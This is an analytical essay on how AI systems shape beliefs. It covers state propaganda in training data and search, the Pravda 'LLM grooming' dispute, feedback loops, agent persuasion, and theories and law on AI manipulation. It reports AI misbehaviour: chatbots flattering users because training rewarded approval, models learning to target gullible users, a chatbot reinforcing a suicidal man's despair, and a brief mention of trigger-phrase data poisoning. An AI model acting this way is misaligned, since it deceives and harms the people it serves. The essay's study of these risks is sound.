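Models also write some of the web's propaganda. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) looked for traces of prompts on 84 websites in one influence campaign and found them on 50. The detector was also a language model, so the count may include some mistakes. One page still carried a note confirming that the model had followed an instruction to talk about Putin positively. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had counted more than 3,000 AI-generated news and information sites by March 2026, according to its former researcher McKenzie Sadeghi. Nobody has to believe this text for it to get from a model to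 the web. *New sources of inaccuracy* raises the possibility that such errors will pollute future training data, but doesn't report measuring this.

### State media in the training data

The path from a government's text to a chatbot's answer is clearest for China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from two sets of articles. One set had 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other had 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

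About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web before anyone collected it.

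The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They trained copies of Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages and unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics had a similar but weaker effect. A commercial model already trained on a lot of Chinese would probably change less.

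Commercial models answer as this account predicts. Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within that country, models praised those in power more in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows a similar pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

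People who write in a given language might like their government more, and the researchers accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations. The training experiment makes those explanations less convincing, since the answers changed when the researchers changed the text. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government scripted its articles to sway people, and developers collected them because they were plentiful and free.

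### The dispute over the Pravda network

Many researchers suspect that the Pravda network, by contrast, deliberately aims its articles at AI models. Its sites mostly republish and translate material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve.

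One sign of this is that hardly anybody reads the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic, was more cautious about motive. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the project's researchers referred only to the network's "potential intent".

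Alyukov and colleagues doubted NewsGuard's 33% figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site, mostly while calling the claim unverified or disputed. All 34 answered narrow questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get round safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

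Later audits haven't settled the rate. Miller's *AI Manipulation* summarises a test in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from another Russian operation, which is under sanctions. In *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Washington think tank FDD looked for state-aligned media in general. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods.

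| Audit | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Confirmed a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cited a Pravda site for any reason | 8% |
| Demos, in Miller | Supported or amplified the sanctioned operation's claims | 16.6% |
| NPR | Did not fully debunk a false claim | about 25% |
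| FDD | Contained material from state-aligned media | 57% |

These figures mostly measure different things. FDD's 57% includes Al Jazeera, a Qatari broadcaster and a very different kind of source from an anonymous Pravda page. NPR's 25% includes muddled answers, such as one in which Meta AI credited a false story to the French magazine *Le Point* and only later said it couldn't confirm the numbers. Averages across chatbots can also mislead. Microsoft's Copilot gave 104 of the 416 answers but nearly all the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found, so it may have cited the network in almost a third of its answers.

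The two explanations are also easier to combine than they first appear. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of questions, not just narrow ones. But flooding the web should work better the less others have written about a topic. Suppose a search engine picks ten pages at random from 500 reliable pages and five Pravda pages. On average, it will pick 0.1 Pravda pages. If there are only five reliable pages, it will pick all five Pravda pages. Real search engines don't choose at random, but the same number of Pravda pages can still be harmless on one topic and dominate the search results on another.

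Their stronger argument is that Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which doesn't look like an effort to find gaps in coverage. But a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill plenty of gaps without looking for them. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to deliberate seeding and others to false stories that had spread widely enough to turn up in searches.

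The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked documents, which describe projects by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. One project called for about 200,000 German web pages, partly to "train" six AI platforms. A contractor's proposal is poor evidence that the plan worked, however, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that such campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

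Propaganda sites seem to have had a patchy influence on chatbots so far. The German Pravda site has published over 800,000 articles in three years, yet chatbots cited the network in answer to only two of 30 queries by the broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce anything from the main site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although the web archive Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A pro-Chinese network built its sites in a way that made Common Crawl save empty pages.

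Training data may matter more in the long run, because a developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches but can't easily remove what a model has learned. Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to "almost certainly" skew future models. That seems too confident, since each monthly crawl contains around two billion pages and DFRLab's own test showed that archived text doesn't always reach a model. DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of various sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is much easier than changing what models write about a war that thousands of other pages describe differently.

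Developers can also filter the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developer excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. A filter like this won't catch a claim from those domains when it's repeated on Wikipedia or in a user's own words.

People who avoid chatbots aren't necessarily safer from falsehoods. In NPR's test, chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

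### Candidates who write for chatbots

In the 2026 US elections, some candidates also tried to influence chatbots' answers by putting text where the chatbots would find it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a tool built by the liberal-leaning group Run for Something that tracks chatbots' answers about a candidate. One candidate was running for the board of a transit district around Denver, and chatbots seemed to have no information about the office. He posted a profile on the election website Ballotpedia and got his opponents listed too, so that the site would show the race.

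The candidate filled a data void with accurate information about everyone in the race, and voters were better off. A less generous candidate could have supplied only a flattering account of himself, and a chatbot with no other source might have repeated it as a neutral description. Voters would have less reason to discount the chatbot's answer than a campaign leaflet.

Consultants now advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit and in Common Crawl. Businesses do the same, and Miller counts more than 50 companies worldwide that specialise in getting text into AI answers. The methods overlap with those of propagandists, so whether a use is honest depends on whether the text is true and whether readers can find out who wrote it. Demos tested for this in its audit, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 31% of the answers used the Russian operation's claims without mentioning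 their source.

### Why one model differs from many advisers

People have always taken advice from slanted sources, such as relatives and newspapers. If the slants are independent, though, they largely cancel out across a population. Suppose each of n people has a different adviser whose slant has a typical size s (its standard deviation) and is as likely to point one way as the other. The average slant then has a typical size of

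s / √n.

A slant that every adviser shares stays the same no matter how many people ask. In the invented example below, human advisers have a typical slant of 10 points on a 100-point scale, while a chatbot has a slant of 1 point.

| People asking for advice | Typical average slant, separate advisers | Average slant, one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

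The chatbot gives any one person much fairer advice than a human adviser does, but across a town of 10,000 it shifts the average advice ten times as far as the human advisers do. The two shifts are equal at n = (10/1)² = 100 people. So even a slant as small as the one Shu and colleagues measured in GPT-4o's historical summaries could matter if a large share of a country relied on the same model.

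But human advisers aren't really independent, because they watch the same television and live in the same places. If the correlation between any two advisers' slants is ρ, the typical average slant becomes

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of only 0.05, this can't fall below 10 × √0.05 ≈ 2.2 points, however many advisers there are, which is more than the chatbot's 1 point. One widely used model is therefore more dangerous than human advice only if its slant exceeds the slant people already share, and researchers haven't compared the two.

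Using several chatbots helps only if their slants differ. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average, though they differ by issue. It recommends showing users several personas with different perspectives at once. This would help if designers gave the personas opposing slants, but five personas that inherit the slant of the same model would provide little more balance than one, even though they would look like five opinions.

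The slant also varies between users. People who ask in Chinese get more favourable answers about China's government than people who ask in English. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards each user's own party. Shifts like that mostly cancel out in a national average, so the average doesn't show that they push the parties further apart.

### When a belief spreads and when it dies out

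A chatbot's direct effect is only the start if the people it convinces go on to convince others. Epidemiologists have a simple way to describe this kind of spread, and it carries over to beliefs:

R = people told × chance that each adopts the belief.

R is the average number of new believers each believer produces. If R is below 1, each round of converts is smaller than the last, and the belief eventually stops spreading. If each believer tells five people, who each have a 10% chance of adopting the belief, R is 0.5. A group of 1,000 believers then produces 500 more, then 250, and so on, for a final total of 1,000/(1 − R) = 2,000.

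| Chance of adoption (five people told) | R | Eventual total from 1,000 believers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 18% | 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 22% | 1.1 | Grows until new people run short |

Small changes matter a great deal when R is close to 1. A chatbot could raise R by supplying better arguments, which make people more likely to adopt the belief, or by drafting posts, which help believers tell more people. It could also lower R by talking believers out of the idea.

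A chatbot can also sustain a belief that would otherwise die out. If each believer convinces an average of 0.5 other people (R = 0.5) and a model convinces 1,000 new people every month, each month's group will eventually lead to another 1,000 believers. The belief will last as long as the model keeps giving the same answer.

A belief is also less likely to die out by chance if it starts with many people at once. Even with an R of 1.2, a belief that starts with one person dies out about 69% of the time, because the first few believers may happen to convince nobody. This assumes that the number of people each believer convinces follows a Poisson distribution. If a chatbot convinces ten people who don't know each other, all ten chains die out only 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 2% of the time.

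Nobody has measured R, the average number of people each believer passes a belief on to, for beliefs that came from a chatbot. It is probably below 1 for most such beliefs, since people tell few others their views on subjects like transport policy, and most of the persuasive effect fades within months. But because R is an average, a few people with large audiences, such as a podcaster with a million listeners, could raise it above 1.

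In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected cases in which a chatbot, often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona that claimed to be conscious. Some users posted prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Anyone who tried such a prompt and liked the result could pass the prompt on, so the persona might reach new users without the involvement of the chatbot's developer.

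Lopez reported her observations without a control group. She looked for people who had posted about these personas, so we can't tell from her cases how many others saw the prompts and ignored them, and without that number we can't calculate R. The personas also may not have spread from person to person at all, because users who talk to the same model about consciousness may get similar replies independently. Researchers could test this by checking how often the personas appear in conversations with people who have never seen the prompts.

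### Feedback between people and models

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested part of the loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They briefly showed people groups of faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time.

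The AI exaggerated the bias because it was trained to match as many human answers as possible. If 53 of every 100 people call an ambiguous group of faces sad, it can match the most answers by always choosing "sad" for that group.

New participants then did the task and saw the AI's answer after giving their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, compared with about 11% when another person disagreed. Over time, their first answers drifted towards "sad". In a different task, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, so feedback can also spread good judgement.

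The experiment covered the path from people to a model and on to new people, which is more of the loop than most studies cover. But the system was an image classifier, and the participants had no opinion about the faces to defend. People may well resist more when a chatbot disagrees with them about abortion.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm* (2025), Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues proposed that repeated feedback between models and people could entrench beliefs. In their account, models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from text those users write. Each round makes common beliefs more common, so variety shrinks and a false belief could become very hard to dislodge. This happens only if people trust what the model tells them and its developer trusts what people write enough to train the model on it.

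The researchers tested the idea in simulations and then in records of real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models. The variety of ideas in those conversations dropped suddenly after the release of some new model versions and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but the drop could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or wrote in a more uniform style. Variety in conversations also differs from variety in beliefs, because someone who uses a chatbot mainly to fix computer code may hold many unusual opinions. Nobody has published a proper test, which would follow the beliefs of users and non-users through several generations of models.

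The loop can spread corrections as well as errors. Journalists and scientists keep adding new information to the web, and chatbots that search the web can find it without being retrained. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data.

### Persuasion among machines

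AI agents, which carry out tasks such as web research with little supervision, read a lot of text that nobody has checked. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it works on another. An agent stated its position on a controversial question, read an argument for the opposite position and had to commit to that position in its own words. It then did an unrelated task, such as researching ways to quit smoking.

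After persuasion, agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more domains than in a baseline condition. This is the opposite of the paper's opening hypothetical, in which an agent consults fewer medical sources after being persuaded about online privacy. In coding tasks, agents finished faster but made larger revisions.

The main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, whose opinions were unstable. It changed its position and kept the new one in 51.5% of trials without a persuasive argument, compared with 63% to 69% with one. A small Llama model changed its position less often with an argument than without one. Agents that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change their behaviour more. The experiments therefore give some evidence that earlier text affects later work, but they don't show a belief passing from one agent to the next.

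In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn about groups of AI agents that pose as people. Each persona would have its own history and writing style, and the group would coordinate its posts, test what works and adapt with little human help. This is a forecast, as the researchers had not observed such a swarm. The nearest example so far is the much smaller set of undisclosed accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit. The campaign in *Propaganda Forensics* mistakenly left its instructions on its own pages, but an operation that made fewer mistakes would be harder to find.

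If such swarms appear, they could make a shared slant look like many independent opinions. A thousand accounts with different names and life stories would seem to offer a thousand separate reasons to believe something, but if one operator gave them all the same goal, a reader would learn only what that operator wanted people to think.

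## Who or what is the source of the manipulation

If one operator gives a thousand fake accounts the same goal, the operator is plainly the manipulator. It is harder to name one when a chatbot flatters millions of people and nobody told it to. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have defended at least four positions:

- Only people manipulate, because manipulation requires intent and a model is a tool.
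- A system can manipulate without intent if its training rewarded influence that gets round people's judgement.
- Manipulation is indifference to whether an influence gives people reasons, and software and companies can both be indifferent in this way.
- AI output should meet stricter standards than human speech, whatever produced it.

### Only people manipulate

Philosophers have traditionally held that deceiving someone requires an intention to deceive, so a stopped clock that makes you miss a train hasn't deceived you. Trickery accounts of manipulation similarly require an intention to make someone adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. It is controversial whether language models have intentions, so on this view the manipulator has to be a person who uses the model.

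Treating people rather than the AI system as the source of manipulation has a practical advantage, because a company can't then blame its software. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) compares an AI system that a person uses directly to a hammer used in a murder, since the hammer has no intent. It also notes that patent offices and courts in Europe, Britain and the United States have refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor. Those rulings are weak support for this view because they decide who can be named as an inventor, not who is to blame when somebody is misled.

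The source of manipulation is hard to identify when nobody intended the influence. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a political campaign whose model writes individual messages to voters, some of them misleading, without the staff knowing. Klenk describes software that tests different designs of a web page on visitors and automatically keeps the most effective one. That design could make a subscription tiresome to cancel, even though the owner only asked for more sales.

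Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, describe how Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a language model, used discriminatory language. He came away convinced that LaMDA was sentient. Google hadn't wanted the model to persuade him of that and put him on leave.

Someone who thinks that only people manipulate can reply that intention covers more than what a person wants. Krook distinguishes three grades of it:

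- Designers directly intend what they set out to achieve. The companion app Replika advertises "an actual emotional connection", so its designers directly intend one.
- They indirectly intend the likely consequences that they know about. In Jeremy Bentham's example, a hunter shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit King William II. Replika's designers may indirectly intend that people spend long periods on the app.
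- They may be answerable for results that they neither wanted nor expected but could reasonably have foreseen, such as users of a social media feed becoming isolated.

With the third grade included, the reply covers nearly everything a company could have tested for, but it no longer requires intent. A road builder can foresee fatal crashes without intending any. The reply now claims only that people are responsible for what their systems do. Someone who thinks that systems can manipulate may well agree, because one party can be responsible for what another does, as when a dog bites a visitor and the owner may have to pay.

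### Systems that training has rewarded for influence

Kenton and colleagues dropped the requirement of intent in 2021, because it is hard to establish what an AI system intends. On their definition, a model's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the model, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- It left the person with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt.
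- It put the person under pressure, because the model would impose a cost for not doing as it asked.

By "benefit", Kenton and colleagues mostly mean that the response serves the model's training objective, for example by earning a higher reward, since a program doesn't benefit in the ordinary sense. This lets them separate manipulation from error. A chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong, and gains nothing when the user believes it, has made an error. It is manipulating the user if it praises a hopeless business plan because praise has earned approval, and the delighted user clicks the thumbs-up. The distinction is useful because developers can change what they reward, while errors have too many causes for anyone to eliminate them all.

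Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition is very broad. It could include a thriller with a plot twist or a joke that briefly misleads people. They would rather cover harmless cases than miss harmful ones. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* uses the term "laundry list" for theories that list several features of manipulation. Klenk objects that each item in such a definition needs a different remedy. For instance, a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence, but it won't relieve pressure.

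It is also unclear how the definition applies when the goal is the deployer's. The chatbots that pushed sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues earned no reward when a customer chose one, because their training was over. If having been rewarded in training for following instructions counts as a benefit, then nearly everything a chatbot does on request benefits it, and the clause about benefit would exclude little.

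*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, sorts possible definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, harm and covertness. It counts a system as manipulative if the system acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly.

A system has an incentive to change people when doing so would help it do well at its task. For example, a system that recommends videos might predict people's choices better if it made their tastes more predictable. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, cite a test for intent that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. A chess program that sacrifices a knight to win the game would meet this test. Some definitions of manipulation don't require harm. Kenton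 and colleagues include manipulation that leaves the person better off, while El-Sayed and colleagues require that it be likely to make the person's decisions worse.

Researchers disagree most about whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Franklin and colleagues accept covertness only as a rough indicator, and Tarsney would leave it out, since people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still fall for it. Klenk objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so victims become responsible for stopping it. The autocomplete experiments lend his objection some support, because telling people about the bias didn't reduce its effect on them.

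The best evidence that manipulation can arise without anyone intending it comes from simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained only to win approval learned to single out gullible users. Tarsney doubts that asking whether a system acts "as though" it were pursuing an incentive avoids the problem of determining its mental states. A model might also push people consistently in one direction without behaving as though it were pursuing any incentive. GPT-4o's historical summaries may be an example. They leaned liberal, but there is no evidence that training rewarded the model for changing readers' politics. An account based on incentives therefore works better for flattery than for political slant.

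### Indifference to reasons

According to Klenk, influence is manipulative if the influencer aims at some effect but doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. For example, a fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their child in distress will use whatever works. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", then switched to "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care.

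On this view, an aim needn't be conscious. The function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching, so the button can be manipulative even if its designer never thought about anyone's reasons. The owner of the self-testing web page also counts as a manipulator, because the owner asked only which version sold more.

Klenk's view applies to the reward model in the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which chose replies only for how persuasive they were likely to be. On his view, this looks like manipulation even when the chosen reply is accurate, which seems harsh when the reply gives someone a good reason. A barrister who presents sound evidence purely to win would also count as manipulative. Klenk could answer that nobody should rely on a source that is honest only as long as honesty is effective. The study's finding that the methods that made chatbots most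 persuasive mostly made them less accurate too supports this answer.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The health assistant in his example shamed the user about a meal, when it might have mentioned how much salt was in it. The difference between the two messages is a sign of indifference, though Klenk accepts that someone still has to work out what revealing reasons involves.

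He also sees a risk that the view would count all generative AI as manipulative, because a program that predicts the next word isn't trying to reveal reasons, whatever it writes. The view then couldn't distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one. A developer could perhaps avoid this by training a model specifically to give people relevant reasons, but would then need a way to check that the training had worked.

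Reading the conversation isn't enough for such a check. As Klenk points out, "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. But auditors often have little besides the conversation to go on, so *ASSERT* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing generative AI, leaves intent out of its definition of deception. It counts a chatbot as deceptive if the chatbot conveys something important, including about its own actions, that is unreliable when checked against the facts supplied for the audit. This definition would cover a chatbot that falsely claims to have booked a ticket, but it could well miss a one-sided summary made up of true sentences.

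### Stricter standards for AI

Tarsney proposes a standard that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think it over, whether or not they reasoned well.

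The chemtrails participant's confidence in the theory went from 49% to 99% after the pitch, then to 10% after the correction. If this person would settle on 5% after reading everything available, only the pitch was deceptive, because it increased the distance from that belief from 44 points to 94, while the correction cut it to 5.

Overstating a good case can also deceive, and whether it does may depend on how one measures distance. Suppose someone would settle on 70%, starts at 50%, and ends at 88% after talking to a chatbot. By subtraction, they are now slightly closer, 18 points away instead of 20. Tarsney also suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a semi-ideal belief q and an actual belief p is

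q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This value rises from 0.082 to 0.115, so by this measure the chatbot has led the person further away. The formula penalises overconfidence more heavily than subtraction does.

There are reasons to hold AI to this standard even though we don't hold people to it. We let a car maker advertise its safety award and leave out a rival's more credible one, because buyers expect this and are roughly as clever as the seller. AI systems may be much better at this kind of selection and can do it on a far larger scale. People may also trust them more. Tarsney, for example, relies so blindly on navigation apps that an app could easily send him past particular billboards. Rules that would be intolerable or unenforceable for human speech may also be workable for software.

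One objection to Tarsney's standard is that it depends on what each person would conclude. A committed conspiracy theorist might read everything relevant and remain just as convinced, in which case an accurate rebuttal that shook their belief would count as deceptive. Tarsney chose a subjective standard deliberately, because a standard based on rational belief would require developers or regulators to decide which beliefs are rational, and their systems could then mislead people for their own good.

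The standard also leaves out how a chatbot gets its result. If the health assistant shamed someone into a diet that they would endorse on reflection, it wouldn't count as manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues would object, at least to deception, because they hold that it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making and is therefore harmful. Tarsney replies to such accounts that bypassing deliberation can be harmless, as when people simply believe a trustworthy source.

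To test properly whether a model misleads people, researchers would have to inform people thoroughly on many questions and compare their beliefs with those of people who had only heard from the model. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for each model, and each model has many modified versions. He suggests training separate AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context. But even a perfect test would only identify misleading output, and someone would still have to work out who should fix it.

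### Which change would remove the effect?

A more practical way to trace manipulation is to ask which change would have removed its effect, who could have made that change, and who knew it was needed. The change might be to the deployer's instruction, the model's training text or post-training, or the user's request.

| Case | Change that would remove most of the effect | Who could make it | Who knew |
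|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that texts voters | A different goal and a wider choice of sources | The campaign and its supplier | Both knew the goal, though perhaps not every message |
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Reversing the update | OpenAI | Some testers had doubts, and OpenAI knew within days of the launch |
| GPT-4o's slanted history summaries | Probably different training text or post-training | OpenAI | Perhaps nobody until researchers measured it |
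| Propaganda planted on the web | Taking the pages down, or keeping them out of searches and training text | The publisher or the chatbot's developer | The publisher, and developers once audits had named the sites |

The evidence is strongest for the flattery, because OpenAI actually made the change. The entry for the history summaries is partly a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the training with different text.

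None of the rows lists users, although they contribute to the manipulation. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) takes up media scholar Simone Natale's idea that people are involved in their own deception. Someone who asks a chatbot what is great about their business plan will get a more positive answer than someone who asks what could make it fail. Users rarely see the answer they would have got to a different question, so they seldom know that they need to ask differently.

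The test sometimes identifies two sources. When researchers told chatbots to promote conspiracy theories, removing the instruction would have prevented the harm. Switching to GPT-5.2 would also have prevented it, because that model mostly argued against the theories despite the instruction.

Suppose a chatbot shifts beliefs by 12 points when a deployer tells it to mislead people and its training lets it comply, but has no effect if either condition is missing. Attributing the full effect to each condition would give a total of 24 points, twice the actual effect. One standard method for dividing the effect, the Shapley value, averages what each cause adds when it is introduced first and when it is introduced second. The instruction adds 0 points if the training is still strict and 12 if it is already lax, for an average of 6. Lax training also averages 6.

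Dividing responsibility equally between the deployer and the developer ignores what each knew and what each would have had to give up to prevent the manipulation. The deployer knew it was asking for lies and could have deleted one sentence. A developer that blocked every request for a one-sided argument would also turn away students preparing for a debate. It still has good reason to block requests for fabricated evidence, which have far fewer honest uses.

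In other cases no single change is enough. If a slant comes from both the training text and the raters' preferences, correcting only one may leave most of the slant. Taking down one propaganda page may achieve nothing if a search then finds a copy. The developer is probably best placed to act, because it can change several things at once.

Companies mostly don't publish the evidence needed to answer the third question. Tarsney proposes that AI-generated content should carry a record of the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. Such a record would have exposed Arya's instructions without users tricking the chatbot into printing them. It wouldn't have explained why Grok searched for Elon Musk's posts, since its prompt contained no instruction to do so.

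### Intention and effect in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It bans anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
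- People consequently make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply to a developer, a deployer or both. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended to manipulate, but "or the effect" suggests that intent isn't required. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives too little weight to "or the effect" when it reads the article as covering only intentional manipulation, a reading that would exclude accurate but misleading answers that nobody planned.

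Krook also quotes only the "objective" half of the phrase but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that the Act treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, so a court could attribute an intention to a chatbot's developers if they should have foreseen the result. He relies on a 2023 draft of the Act. The final version keeps the explanation that providers and deployers needn't have intended the harm. It also rules out presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the system and beyond their control.

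In non-binding guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, the European Commission also gives weight to effects. It accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers favour them, and that the ban can apply even if no person intended this. This position is close to that of Kenton and colleagues.

Proving harm is probably the greater obstacle. Krook discusses a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to press reports, the chatbot reinforced his despair about the climate and told him that they would live together in heaven. His widow believes he would still be alive without it. Krook thinks this kind of harm is now foreseeable, but a court would also need evidence that the conversations caused the death of a man who was already desperate.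 Indirect intention is also hard to argue, because his death did not serve the company's interest in keeping his attention.

Most influence measured in experiments would fall well short of causing significant harm. A slightly slanted history summary wouldn't cause such harm. The flattery of April 2025 comes closer because it could encourage dangerous decisions, but each claimant would have to show what difference the chatbot made. *Beyond Accuracy* is therefore right that many accurate but misleading answers will fall outside the ban, even if it is wrong about the main reason.

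### The Character.AI lawsuit

American courts have approached the question through product liability law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She argued that the company had designed the app in a way that made children dependent on it.

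In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, but she wasn't yet prepared to hold that it was speech.

A defective design claim depends on whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and whether the defect caused the injury. It doesn't require that the company intended harm. Answering those two questions is much like asking what change would have prevented the injury. No jury answered them in this case. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, on terms they didn't publish. The ruling shows such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial court, so other courts can disagree.

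### What developers accept as their responsibility

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to cause harm on a severe scale by systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. Its later experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model had a covert goal, test for the same kind of danger.

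The threshold assumes that somebody misuses the model. That fits a propagandist well, but nobody misuses the model when flattery arises from training. The threshold also concerns severe harm, so a model could manipulate many people in small ways without reaching it.

Persuasion was one of four risks OpenAI tracked under the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and it rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. In April 2025 it took persuasion off the list. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

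A test before launch can't reveal who will use a model or how widely a message will spread. But developers can test before launch whether a model will invent evidence on request, and they can change that behavior through training, as the refusals by GPT-5.2 suggest.

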